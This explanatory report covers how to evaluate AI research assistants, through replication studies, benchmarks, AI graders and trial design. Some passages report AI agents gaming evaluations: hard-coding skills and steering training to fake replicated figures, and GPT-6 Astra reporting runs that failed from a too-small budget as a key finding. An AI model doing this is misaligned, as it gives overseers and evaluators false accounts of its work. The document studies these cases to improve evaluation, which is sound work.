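| Match the numbers to the logs | The paper reports what the code produced | Very little, if the logs exist | The wording can exaggerate a correct number |
| Rerun the code | The same data and code give the same result | Computing time and repairs to old code | The paper's emphasis influences which results people check |
| Rebuild the experiment from the paper | The method, as described, gives the result | Hours to months of skilled work | Nobody can follow a vague description |
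| Test the claim on new data | The claim holds beyond the original data | New data, and often new participants | The wording of the claim affects what counts as a fair test |
| Check a proof by machine | The theorem follows from the axioms | Writing out every step in a formal language | The English summary may not match the formal theorem |

If a paper reports an accuracy of 71.3%, a program can look for that number in the experiment's output files. This catches typing errors and invented numbers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Most developers don't publish the records an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Of the 24 automated research systems examined in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues,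 2026), 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with random seeds or execution traces.

A reported number can match the log and still be wrong. If test data leaked into the training data, the logged accuracy is inflated, and rerunning the code repeats the leak and gives the same number. Someone who writes new code from the paper's description is more likely to avoid the mistake and get a different answer.

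Rebuilding depends on how well the authors described their method. If they left out the learning rate, the replicator has to guess it, and a failure may be due more to a wrong guess than to a false claim. The paper should lose some credit for the omission, but the evaluator should record "could not be rebuilt" separately from "rebuilt, and the result was different".

Before testing a claim on new data, an evaluator has to decide what the claim was. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on what the original claim was about. Cautiously worded claims are also harder to refute, because almost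 any result is compatible with "the method may help on some datasets". An evaluator can limit this problem by writing down, before the test, which result would count as a failure.

### How often published research passes

The largest set of human results comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It began in 2019 and grew to include 865 researchers, who analysed 3,900 social science papers published from 2009 to 2018, according to The New York Times (2026). Its main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Tyner and colleagues tested claims on new data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, recomputed results from the original data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts per study reanalysed the original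 data using whatever methods they thought justified.

| Check | Papers | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Run or adapt the authors' code on their data | 83 | 75% exactly, 88% at least approximately |
| Write new code for the authors' data | 22 | 43% exactly, 73% at least approximately |
| Rebuild the dataset from its sources and write new code | 40 | 11% exactly, 38% at least approximately |
| Let other analysts choose the analysis | 100 | 34% same result, 74% same conclusion |
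| Test the claim on new data | 164 | 49% |

The first three rows come from the accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, whose totals differ by about a point from the published ones. "Approximately" means within 15% of the original effect, or within 0.05 for a p-value. The fourth row gives shares of individual reanalyses, and the last counts a replication as a pass if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

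These pass rates cover only papers that someone could check. Of the 600 papers that Miske and colleagues drew at random, only 144 had data available from the authors. In total, 105 papers, or 17.5% of the sample, passed at least approximately. Most of the others could not be checked because their data were unavailable.

Authors who share their code may also be more careful, which could explain part of the difference between the first three rows. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the same articles from two starting points. It reports on 67 teams that checked 64 articles from a single journal, published in 2024 and 2025. The results were fully reproducible in 58.2% of cases when the teams started from the authors' final dataset, but in only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Much of what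 can go wrong happens while researchers clean data and exclude participants, steps that a paper usually describes in a few sentences.

Language models have made rerunning code much cheaper. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), a model worked through 4,452 published packages of data and code from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendix for 3,460 of them (78%). This rate isn't directly comparable with the much better SCORE figures, because the model checked articles and appendices in full, while the SCORE analysts checked selected claims. A discrepancy can also be one wrong number in an appendix, which doesn't refute the article.

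When SCORE teams tested claims on new data, 40% of papers showed no significant effect and 10% showed an effect in the opposite direction. The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results, which tend to include lucky overestimates. Small samples are a less likely explanation, since the replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

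The 49% also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original study with its replication, which counts the original data as part of the evidence that it replicated. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) used simulations based on the SCORE data to show that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm verdict, whichever definition one uses.

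An AI research assistant whose claims replicated half the time would roughly match the papers in these well-known journals. That is only a loose standard for machine learning, where new runs are cheaper and the typical errors are different.

Predicting whether claims will replicate would take even less work. Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports the final round of a competition for automated methods, in August 2026. Eight of the 15 teams did better than they would have by always predicting a 50% chance. Of the claims that the teams' best models rated most likely to replicate, 61% did, compared with 29% of those rated least likely. Choosing each team's best model afterwards makes these results look better than they should, and there were only 41 claims. Such predictions may help an evaluator decide what to check, but they don't replace the check. A model that reads the paper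 may also be responding to its prose.

### Human teams with and without AI

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* reports a randomized trial of AI help with checking published social science. The trial involved 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant, or let ChatGPT lead with minimal human guidance. The teams tried to reproduce published results, looked for coding errors and proposed robustness checks, which test whether a result survives reasonable changes to the analysis.

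Teams with an AI assistant reproduced results about as well as teams without one, and AI-led teams did worse. The groups differed more clearly in detecting errors. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, an earlier version of the same work, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) found that human-only teams detected significantly more major errors than either other group. AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams.

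The working paper dates from January 2025, so its finding on AI-led checking is probably out of date, and its finding that AI help did not improve on human-only teams may be too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that in July 2026 the best model detected 99% of errors in a test with one error per paper, up from around 30% eighteen months earlier. The working paper's design is still worth copying because it measures reproduced results and detected errors instead of asking readers how thorough a team's report seems.

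### Agents that know the answer may be no

Most tests of AI replication use only papers that are supposed to be right, so an agent that always confirms the claim can look competent. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 39 claims from SCORE, of which 20 had replicated and 19 had not, so always answering "it replicates" would be right 51% of the time.

An agent first extracts the details of the claim from the paper and searches the web for new data. It then plans and runs the replication, and decides whether the result meets the criterion the human team set in advance. In the main test, the agents received the human team's replication data and code whether or not their own search succeeded. GPT-4o graded most of the intermediate steps by comparing them with the human team's documents. Grading the final verdict requires no such judgement, only a check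 of whether it matches the human team's verdict.

| Model | GPT-4o's score for interpreting the results (0 to 100) | Correct verdicts out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.5 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 91.3 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.0 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 24 |

GPT-5-mini earned 87 points for its interpretations but got fewer verdicts right than an agent that always answers yes. The interpretation score covers 13 items, most of which are not the verdict, so it need not closely match verdict accuracy. But an evaluator who saw only the interpretation scores would have picked o3 over GPT-5 and thought highly of all four agents. As with original papers, a plausible account of a replication is easier to produce than a correct one.

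GPT-5's 77% is based on only 39 claims, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. All four models are old by late-2026 standards. The agents also had the humans' code in this test, and GPT-5's verdicts became less accurate when it had to write its own. Finding new data was harder still. GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 of 19 studies, but it found every required source for only three.

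The human verdicts can also be wrong. Each one is based on a single replication, so an agent that disagrees with it may occasionally be right.

### Rebuilding experiments in simulators

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 93 papers in fields from antenna design to computational chemistry. The agent gets the paper, a description of the result it must reproduce, and the field's specialist software. It has 4 to 72 hours, depending on the task.

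The agent must hand in a package that runs on its own. The evaluators delete its results, rerun it in a clean environment without internet access, and grade only the new output. Each task has a hidden rubric, typically with 38 criteria, such as whether the simulated antenna has the right shape and whether the simulation converged. Programs check what they can, including units and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6-sol grades the rest. It may use the agent's report to find evidence but not as a substitute for evidence, so an agent gains little from describing a failed simulation well.

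The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the available credit on average, but it fully rebuilt (scored above 90% on) only 13 of the 93 experiments (14%). For 71 of the experiments, none of the ten agents managed a full rebuild. The experts who built the benchmark had run a working version of every experiment, so false claims in the papers can't explain these failures.

The agents were better at setting up and running a simulation than at showing that it supported the claim. GPT-6 Astra earned 73% of the credit for modelling and 69% for execution, but 53% for validation. For one optical component, it got full credit for running the simulation and 42% for the results. Across all the agents, only 17% of the attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution passed the 90% threshold. So the partial score of 59% doesn't mean the agent confirmed 59% of the claims.

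The grader, GPT-5.6-sol, was also one of the agents it graded. It came fourth, behind two models from another developer, so any favouritism was not enough to put it first. Favouritism could still have raised its score or that of GPT-6 Astra, which led the next agent by less than one point. The full rate also depends on the choice of a 90% threshold, so an agent that scored 89% everywhere would have a full rate of zero.

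### Training an agent to replicate

A benchmark's grader matters more once a developer trains an agent to score well on it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes 310 tasks made from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science, with 242 tasks for training and 68 for testing. In each task, the agent sees a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the figure from its own experiment. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power, so the agent has to design a smaller version that still tests the claim.

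The trained agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model that gives instructions to a much larger coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5. Its grader is also Codex with GPT-5.5, using a rubric that another model wrote for each task. The grader can inspect the code, run it again and read everything that the agent did. It scores five things equally:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
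- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it acted honestly

Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks. This is strong evidence of better replication only if the grader agrees closely with experts. On a set of tasks where people with research experience ranked the attempts, the rank correlation was 0.19 between the grader and a human, 0.30 between two humans, and 0.66 between two runs of the grader. Assuming no ties, this means the grader and a human ordered a pair of attempts the same way about 60% of the time, compared with 65% for two humans and 83% for two runs of the grader. Falck and colleagues had picked these tasks because their grader and a simpler one disagreed most on them, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher.

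In a second test, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, about twice as many as expected by chance. But the test included only cases where the grader had already rated Faraday much better, so Falck and colleagues say it can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average. Since Faraday's training rewarded higher scores from this grader, some of its lead may come from habits that the grader rewards and experts don't care about. A fifth of the score is for visual resemblance, which is partly presentation.

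### Copied and invented results

An agent that has read the paper can produce the answer the evaluator expects without doing the experiment. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, warns that a system with prior knowledge that A leads to B can write a convincing chain of steps between them without deriving anything.

Falck and colleagues found several cases of this among the strongest agents. One paper claimed that an AI agent could learn skills by exploring a game and then use them on new tasks. Claude wrote a library of finished skills, including those that solved the new tasks, so its figure was not evidence of learning. In another paper, a network was trained to produce regular pulses. Codex chose starting values that steered the network towards the right behaviour, then picked a moment in training when the output looked right. Faraday's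 coding agent also tried to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. Falck and colleagues picked these examples from the tasks on which Faraday had its largest leads, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

A clean second run catches an agent that copies old output files into its package, but not one that writes the answer into its code, because a program that prints "71.3%" will print it every time. An evaluator can catch the hard-coded answer by changing the input, for example by shuffling the labels in the dataset. The accuracy of a genuine experiment should then fall to about the level of guessing, while a hard-coded number stays the same.

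Removing the published result from the paper also helps, but only if the agent can't find it elsewhere. Faraday and the competing systems had internet access, and the papers were well known.

Integrity problems also seem common when agents write original papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a test in which nine agents produced 135 papers. Only three of the agents produced any that passed the integrity review.

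Grading against a published paper can also penalize honest agents. Abram points out that many papers contain errors, and an agent that finds one and gets the correct result will be marked as failing. Evaluators should therefore have an expert review disagreements with the paper, at least when the agent explains why it thinks the paper is wrong.

### When a machine checks the proof

Mathematics is the extreme case because a program can check an argument completely. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and each step of its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Ding and colleagues call this the purest case of verification. A valid proof passes whether it is short and elegant or clumsy and 50,000 lines long, so the weight on presentation in the simple scoring model is zero.

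A proof assistant checks the formal theorem, but readers usually read the English version, and the two can differ in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers gives 2 − 3 = 0, so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what its author intended. A theorem can also be true only because no object satisfies its assumptions. An expert therefore still has to read the definitions and the theorem statement, but not the proof. A proof assistant also can't check whether the abstract oversells the theorem's importance.

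A correct proof may also fall short of what mathematicians want. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

If they are right about the goal, clear exposition is part of what a mathematical paper is for, and an evaluation that removes all of it misses some of the paper's value. But readers' impressions are a poor measure of understanding. In the experiment with science undergraduates, easier abstracts raised confidence more reliably than comprehension. An evaluator could instead credit exposition for what it helps readers do, for example by giving each mathematician one of two proofs of the same theorem and testing whether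 they can adapt its method to a related problem.

Outside mathematics, even a perfect proof covers only part of the argument. Abram notes that theoretical physicists also have to connect their equations to experiments, and a proof assistant can't check whether someone chose the right equations for a real material.

### How much one success or failure shows

A failed replication is stronger evidence against a claim when the replicator would have been more likely to confirm a true one. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that half of the claims tested are true and that a false claim passes by luck 2.5% of the time.

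| Chance that the replicator confirms a true claim | Chance that the claim is true after a success | Chance that the claim is true after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 9% |
| 60% | 96% | 29% |
| 14% | 85% | 47% |

The last row uses the full rate of the best agent in *PaperBenchX*. A failure by this agent lowers the chance that the claim is true only from 50% to 47%. A success is much more informative, as long as the agent doesn't cheat. If it also produced a convincing fake for 14% of the false claims, a success would leave the chance at 50%. Before using an agent as a replicator, an evaluator should therefore test it on claims that experts have confirmed and on others that they have refuted.

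Even a human replication can fail because of a mistake or an unnoticed difference in the method, and a successful one may repeat a flaw in the original. Tyner and colleagues note that two studies can use the same faulty measure and get the same result, which is misinterpreted in both.

Replicable claims can also be trivial. "More training data improves accuracy" will pass most tests, and an assistant could reach a replication rate near 100% by never testing anything doubtful. Tyner and colleagues say that nobody knows the best replication rate, because researchers who take risks should produce some false leads. Evaluators therefore also need to judge, separately from the replication rate, how much the claims would matter if they were true.

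The choice of which claims to test matters as much as the tests. A developer that chooses which of its assistant's results to replicate will probably pick the ones most likely to hold up. Random selection prevents this only if the selected results are then tested. SCORE started with a random sample of 1,500 eligible papers, but teams began work on only 198 and finished 164. Which papers they replicated depended on cost and on who was available, and psychology's share grew from 25% of the eligible papers to 35% of the finished replications.

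An evaluator of AI assistants should draw claims at random from everything each assistant produced, including papers its developer would rather not show, and report how many of those claims nobody managed to test. The sample also has to be fairly large. If 15 of 30 claims replicate, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, and reliably telling an assistant with a 60% replication rate from one with 50% takes nearly 400 claims from each.

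## How trials of AI research assistants are run and how to combine the controls

Most evaluations of AI research assistants use only one or two of these controls. A trial may assign thousands of papers at random but never measure their quality, or measure quality carefully but let every system write in its own style.

### The AI Scientist's own reviewer

Yamada and colleagues claim that newer language models improve the AI Scientist's papers. Their evidence is scores from their Automated Reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. They plotted the scores against the release date of the model the AI Scientist used, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. Each point is the average of three or six papers, and release date accounts for about 52% of the variation in the scores.

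The trend is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001), but better prose and better software may both contribute to it. The data points come from two versions of the AI Scientist, an older one that starts from human-written code and a newer one that writes its own. If the newest models ran mainly in the newer version, part of the trend is due to the software around the model.

Another experiment by Yamada and colleagues is probably a better test of the science. They varied how many experiments the system could try for each paper and scored 30 papers at each setting. Scores rose with the number of experiments allowed. If the same model wrote all the papers, its writing skill can't explain the rise, although strong results are easier to write up well. The improvement was less than a point, with all the averages between 3.2 and 4.0 out of 10.

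The Automated Reviewer also makes different mistakes from human reviewers, even though its balanced accuracy matches theirs. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected, and rejected 17% of those that ICLR had accepted. The human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment showed the reverse pattern, wrongly rejecting papers at a higher rate than they wrongly accepted them. Leniency alone would not create an upward trend, because it raises the scores of old and new models alike, but a bias toward fluent, unsound papers could. The blinded workshop test covered only three papers, too few to show whether it did.

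### Five systems and three AI reviewers

In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) compared four systems on the same 15 research proposals: two versions of the AI Scientist, CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper. The proposals came from FARS, which had already written a paper on each, bringing the total to 75 papers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each paper from 1 to 5.

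The FARS papers averaged between 2.1 and 2.5, depending on the reviewer. Claude gave the other 60 papers the lowest possible score, and Gemini did the same for all but one. The comparison therefore provides almost no information about how the other four systems rank against one another.

Most of the agreement between Gemini and Claude (a rank correlation of 0.91) comes from both reviewers ranking FARS above everything else. Ravideshik and Kejriwal treat this agreement as a sign that the scores are reliable, but among the 15 FARS papers alone, the published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.17. GPT-5.4 agreed weakly with both Gemini and Claude (about 0.32 across all the papers).

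FARS's largest lead was on clarity, so some of its advantage may come from presentation. But the reviewers' comments suggest that much of it comes from substance. On one proposal, they complained that the AI Scientist's papers did not implement the core method, which is a serious fault however well a paper is written.

The systems also competed on unequal terms. FARS had written the proposals itself and had 160 graphics processors, while the other four ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Both versions of the AI Scientist wrote three papers per proposal, and a language model merged them into one. The prose and the selection of results that reviewers judged therefore came partly from the merging model.

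Nobody replicated any of the results, and no people reviewed the papers. Giving the AI reviewers the code and logs would have helped. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares an AI reviewer that reads only the paper with reviewers that also inspect this kind of material, and concludes that the paper-only reviewer can't be trusted on its own.

### An AI judge and a human panel disagree

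In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), 35 student teams wrote one-page research proposals and revised them a week later, producing 36 proposals with AI help and 34 without. Human reviewers and four AI models rated each proposal from 1 to 5 on five criteria and on overall quality. The table shows how much higher GPT-4.1 and the human panel rated the AI-assisted proposals.

| Rating | GPT-4.1 | Human panel |
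|---|---|---|
| Average of all six ratings | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| Overall quality | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Novelty | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| Broad applicability | +0.35 | −0.16 |

An evaluator with only GPT-4.1's scores would have concluded that AI help improved the proposals. GPT-4.1's scores were also closer to the human scores on average than any other model's, so checking overall agreement would not have revealed the problem.

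The evidence for a bias is only suggestive. GPT-4.1's preference is significant (p = 0.036), but that test treats a team's original and revised proposals as independent. If the two usually get similar scores, there are effectively 35 data points, not 70, and the p-value rises to about 0.14. The human panel's result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for overall quality of −0.21 to +0.29, which includes GPT-4.1's +0.18.

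The assisted and unassisted teams worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1's judgments may reflect differences between the questions. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the differences between the groups as associations. In the human ratings, revision mattered more than AI help. A week of revision raised overall quality by 0.18 points, so a trial has to give both groups the same amount of time.

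Even when human and AI judges agree, both may be responding to the prose. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which an AI judge and former journal editors both preferred AI-written reviews in the large majority of cases.

### A large randomized trial of AI feedback

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoided unequal groups by randomizing 31,020 arXiv preprints from early 2024. For about half of the preprints, the authors received an email with a link to AI feedback, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. The other authors were not contacted.

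Over the next month, the feedback group averaged 0.044 revised versions per paper, and the control group averaged 0.039. That is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only about five extra revisions per 1,000 papers. The difference is significant, and the random assignment is good evidence that the emails caused it. However, the content of the feedback may not have been the cause, because any email about a preprint might remind its authors to upload a new version.

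Wang and colleagues used software to classify the edits but did not measure whether the papers improved. They found almost no difference in surface changes. Substantive changes were somewhat more common in the feedback group, but Wang and colleagues call this difference only directional. Rating the papers would not have helped much, because if each extra revision improved a paper by half a point, the group's average would rise by only 0.0025 points.

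Although the assistant only gave advice, its feedback also seems to have affected how the authors wrote later. Among those who had shown little sign of using AI before, the estimated share of AI text in their abstracts over the following year was 15.0% in the feedback group and 14.2% in the control group.

In a trial that began in February 2026, Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla plan to give 64 economists a suite of AI research tools and another 64 feedback from a general-purpose AI (*Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, 2026). Both groups can use AI to polish their English, so better grammar should explain less of any difference than it would if the second group had no AI. But the main research outcomes are the numbers of papers submitted and published, which don't measure whether the findings are right. The trial can reliably detect only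 effects of at least about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of professional editing on economists' ratings.

### Hand-graded work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work. Its staff grade each output by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and the output's score is the share of rubric items it meets. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

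The 17-point gap shows that two assistants can look equal on benchmarks and differ a lot in practical work, but its exact size is uncertain. An earlier round in October had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. With so few, one task on which one model earned full marks and the other earned none would change the gap by nine points.

A mistake from the October round shows why graders need to check the underlying work as well as the write-up. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran with a token budget too small for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the report might have found this interesting, and rewriting the report in a standard style would not have corrected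 the mistake.

A rubric makes it harder for a good introduction to raise every score, but it doesn't separate presentation from substance. Some of Epoch's tasks are mainly about presentation, such as designing a clear chart.

The table shows which controls each evaluation had.

| Evaluation | Comparable groups | Control for prose | Human ratings of quality | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues' trend | Same system, in two versions | No | No | No |
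| Ravideshik and Kejriwal | Same proposals, unequal resources | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Mostly different questions | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Random assignment | No | No | No |
| Epoch AI | Same tasks | Partial, through a rubric | Yes | No |

### A combined trial

An evaluator could put the missing controls together in four steps:

1. Recruit researchers with projects they haven't started, and randomly assign each project to the assistant or to no assistance. Give both groups the same deadline and computing budget.
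2. Have a model that played no part in the research rewrite each finished paper in one common style, and check that the substance is unchanged.
3. Show each judge either the original or the standardized version of a paper, never both. Hide the source, and ask for guesses about it only after all the scores are in.
4. Before anyone sees the scores, draw a random sample of papers from each group for replication and write down what would count as a failure.

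Each judge should read equal numbers of papers from all four combinations of group and prose, so that a harsh judge lowers all four averages equally.

A no-assistance control is difficult to enforce now that so many researchers use AI. It may be more realistic to let the control group use its ordinary tools, as Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla do. The trial then measures what the assistant adds to those tools, which is what most buyers want to know.

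The evaluator has to count every project that starts, finished or not. Suppose 90 of 100 assisted projects and 70 of 100 unassisted ones lead to a paper. If the assistant mainly rescued weak projects, the extra 20 papers will lower the assisted group's average score and make the assistant look worse, even though it helped more projects produce papers. The evaluator should report completion rates next to the scores and decide in advance how to score an unfinished project.

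### Working through the scores

Suppose the judges give these average scores, which are invented, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Original prose | Standardized prose |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Assisted | 5.8 | 5.7 |

An ordinary trial would produce only the scores in the left column and would report a gain of 5.8 − 5.0 = 0.8 points. When all the papers have the same style, the gain is 5.7 − 5.5 = 0.2 points. The other 0.6 points disappear because standardizing the style raised the unassisted papers' scores by 0.5 and lowered the assisted papers' scores by 0.1.

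If the rewriting worked as intended, about three-quarters of the gain came from presentation. In the simple scoring model, 0.2 is the weight on substance times the change in substance, and 0.6 is the same product for presentation. Some of the 0.6 may come from useful clarity, but 0.2 is the starting point for anyone interested only in the science.

The difference can also have the opposite sign. If the assistant does good research but describes it badly, the gain will be larger in standardized prose than in the original.

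The subtraction is misleading if the rewriting changed the substance. Suppose the rewriting model filled gaps in the unassisted papers, and this accounted for 0.2 of their 0.5-point improvement. A faithful rewrite would then have scored 5.3, and the gain with prose held equal would have been 0.4, twice the measured gain. Cutting real detail from the assisted papers would also make the measured gain too small.

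The gain measured in equal prose can also depend on which common style is used. A very terse style might hide the value of a clever control experiment, making the measured gain too small. The evaluator could use a second common style for some of the papers to see whether the gain stays near 0.2.

Finally, 0.2 is still an opinion about a text, which is why the trial also needs replication.

### How many papers and reviews

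For a comparison of two groups, a common rule gives the number of independent reviews that each group needs:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which rounds up to 16σ²/δ².

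With σ = 1.59 and δ = 0.4, each group needs 16σ²/δ² = 16 × 2.53/0.16 ≈ 253 reviews. For effects of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 standard deviations, the same formula gives 25, 64 and 400 people per group, close to the 25, 64 and 393 that Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla calculate in their registered plan.

Reviews that share a paper are not independent, because they all depend on how good that paper happens to be. With m reviews per paper, and a correlation of r between two reviews of the same paper, the number of reviews has to increase by a factor of:

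1 + (m − 1) × r

The table uses r = 0.19, Arbuzov and colleagues' estimate for ICLR. The last column assumes that a review takes one hour and a project takes 100 hours, roughly as in the study that carried out research ideas.

| Reviews per paper | Papers per group | Reviews per group | Total hours per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 253 | 25,600 |
| 2 | 151 | 302 | 15,400 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 10,400 |
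| 10 | 69 | 690 | 7,600 |
| 20 | 59 | 1,180 | 7,100 |

Projects take much longer than reviews, so it makes sense to collect many more reviews per paper than a conference would. Beyond about ten reviews per paper, adding more does little to reduce the number of papers needed. Even with unlimited reviews, each group would still need about 48 papers.

These figures are for one version of each paper, so the two-by-two trial needs twice as many reviews but no more projects. With 69 papers per group and ten reviews of each version, the margin of error for the gain in equal prose would be about 0.28 points, so the trial could not distinguish the example's gain of 0.2 from zero. Detecting that gain reliably would take about 275 papers per group.

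The same trial would estimate the 0.6 points for presentation more precisely, to within about 0.2 if rewriting affects all papers similarly. Each paper appears in both styles, so its quality cancels out when the evaluator measures the effect of rewriting. It doesn't cancel out when the evaluator compares assisted with unassisted projects, because those are different projects. So a trial large enough to show that presentation matters may be much too small to show whether the science improved.

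### Calibrating cheap scores with replications

Replicating every paper would usually cost too much. An evaluator can instead score every paper with a cheaper method, such as an AI reviewer, and replicate a random sample from each group. The evaluator then corrects each group's scores by the average difference between the replication results and the cheaper scores in that group's sample.

Suppose each group has 100 papers and an AI reviewer estimates the chance that each paper's main claim will replicate. The evaluator then tries to replicate 30 randomly chosen papers from each group. All the numbers are invented.

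| | Assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer's average estimate, all 100 papers | 70% | 55% |
| AI reviewer's average estimate, the 30 replicated papers | 72% | 53% |
| Share of the 30 that replicated | 50% | 50% |
| Correction, in percentage points | −22 | −3 |
| Calibrated replication rate | 48% | 52% |

The AI reviewer put the assisted papers 15 points ahead, but after calibration they are 4 points behind. The replications are good evidence that the AI reviewer overrates the assisted papers. They don't show which group is better, because the margin of error on the 4-point difference is about 23 points.

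The evaluator has to calculate the correction separately for each group, because a single correction would lower both averages equally and leave the false 15-point lead unchanged. The scores from Chen and colleagues, with the human panel's ratings taking the place of the replications, suggest that this can happen in practice. GPT-4.1 rated the overall quality of unassisted proposals 0.35 points higher than people did, and that of AI-assisted ones 0.49 points higher. Subtracting the average of these two differences would correct for GPT-4.1's generally higher ratings but leave the extra 0.14 points it gave AI-assisted proposals.

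How much calibration improves on using the replications alone depends on how well the cheap scores predict the results. If an evaluator replicates k of N papers, and the scores have a correlation of c with the results, the estimate is about as precise as one from this many replications alone:

k ÷ (1 − c² × (1 − k/N))

If 30 of 100 papers are replicated, a correlation of 0.8 between the AI reviewer's predictions and the replication results makes those 30 replications as informative as about 54. A correlation of 0.5 makes them as informative as 36, and a correlation of 0.2 only 31. Automated predictions of replication are still fairly weak, so for now calibration mainly removes the AI reviewer's bias and won't greatly reduce the number of replications needed.

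The cost of those replications depends mostly on the field. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that runs psychology studies at an average cost of about $114 each, but 288 human participants were also paid about $4,500 in total. At that rate, paying participants for 60 replications would cost $270,000. In machine learning, a new experiment often needs only computing time, so an evaluator may be able to replicate most of the papers and rely much less on the cheap scores.
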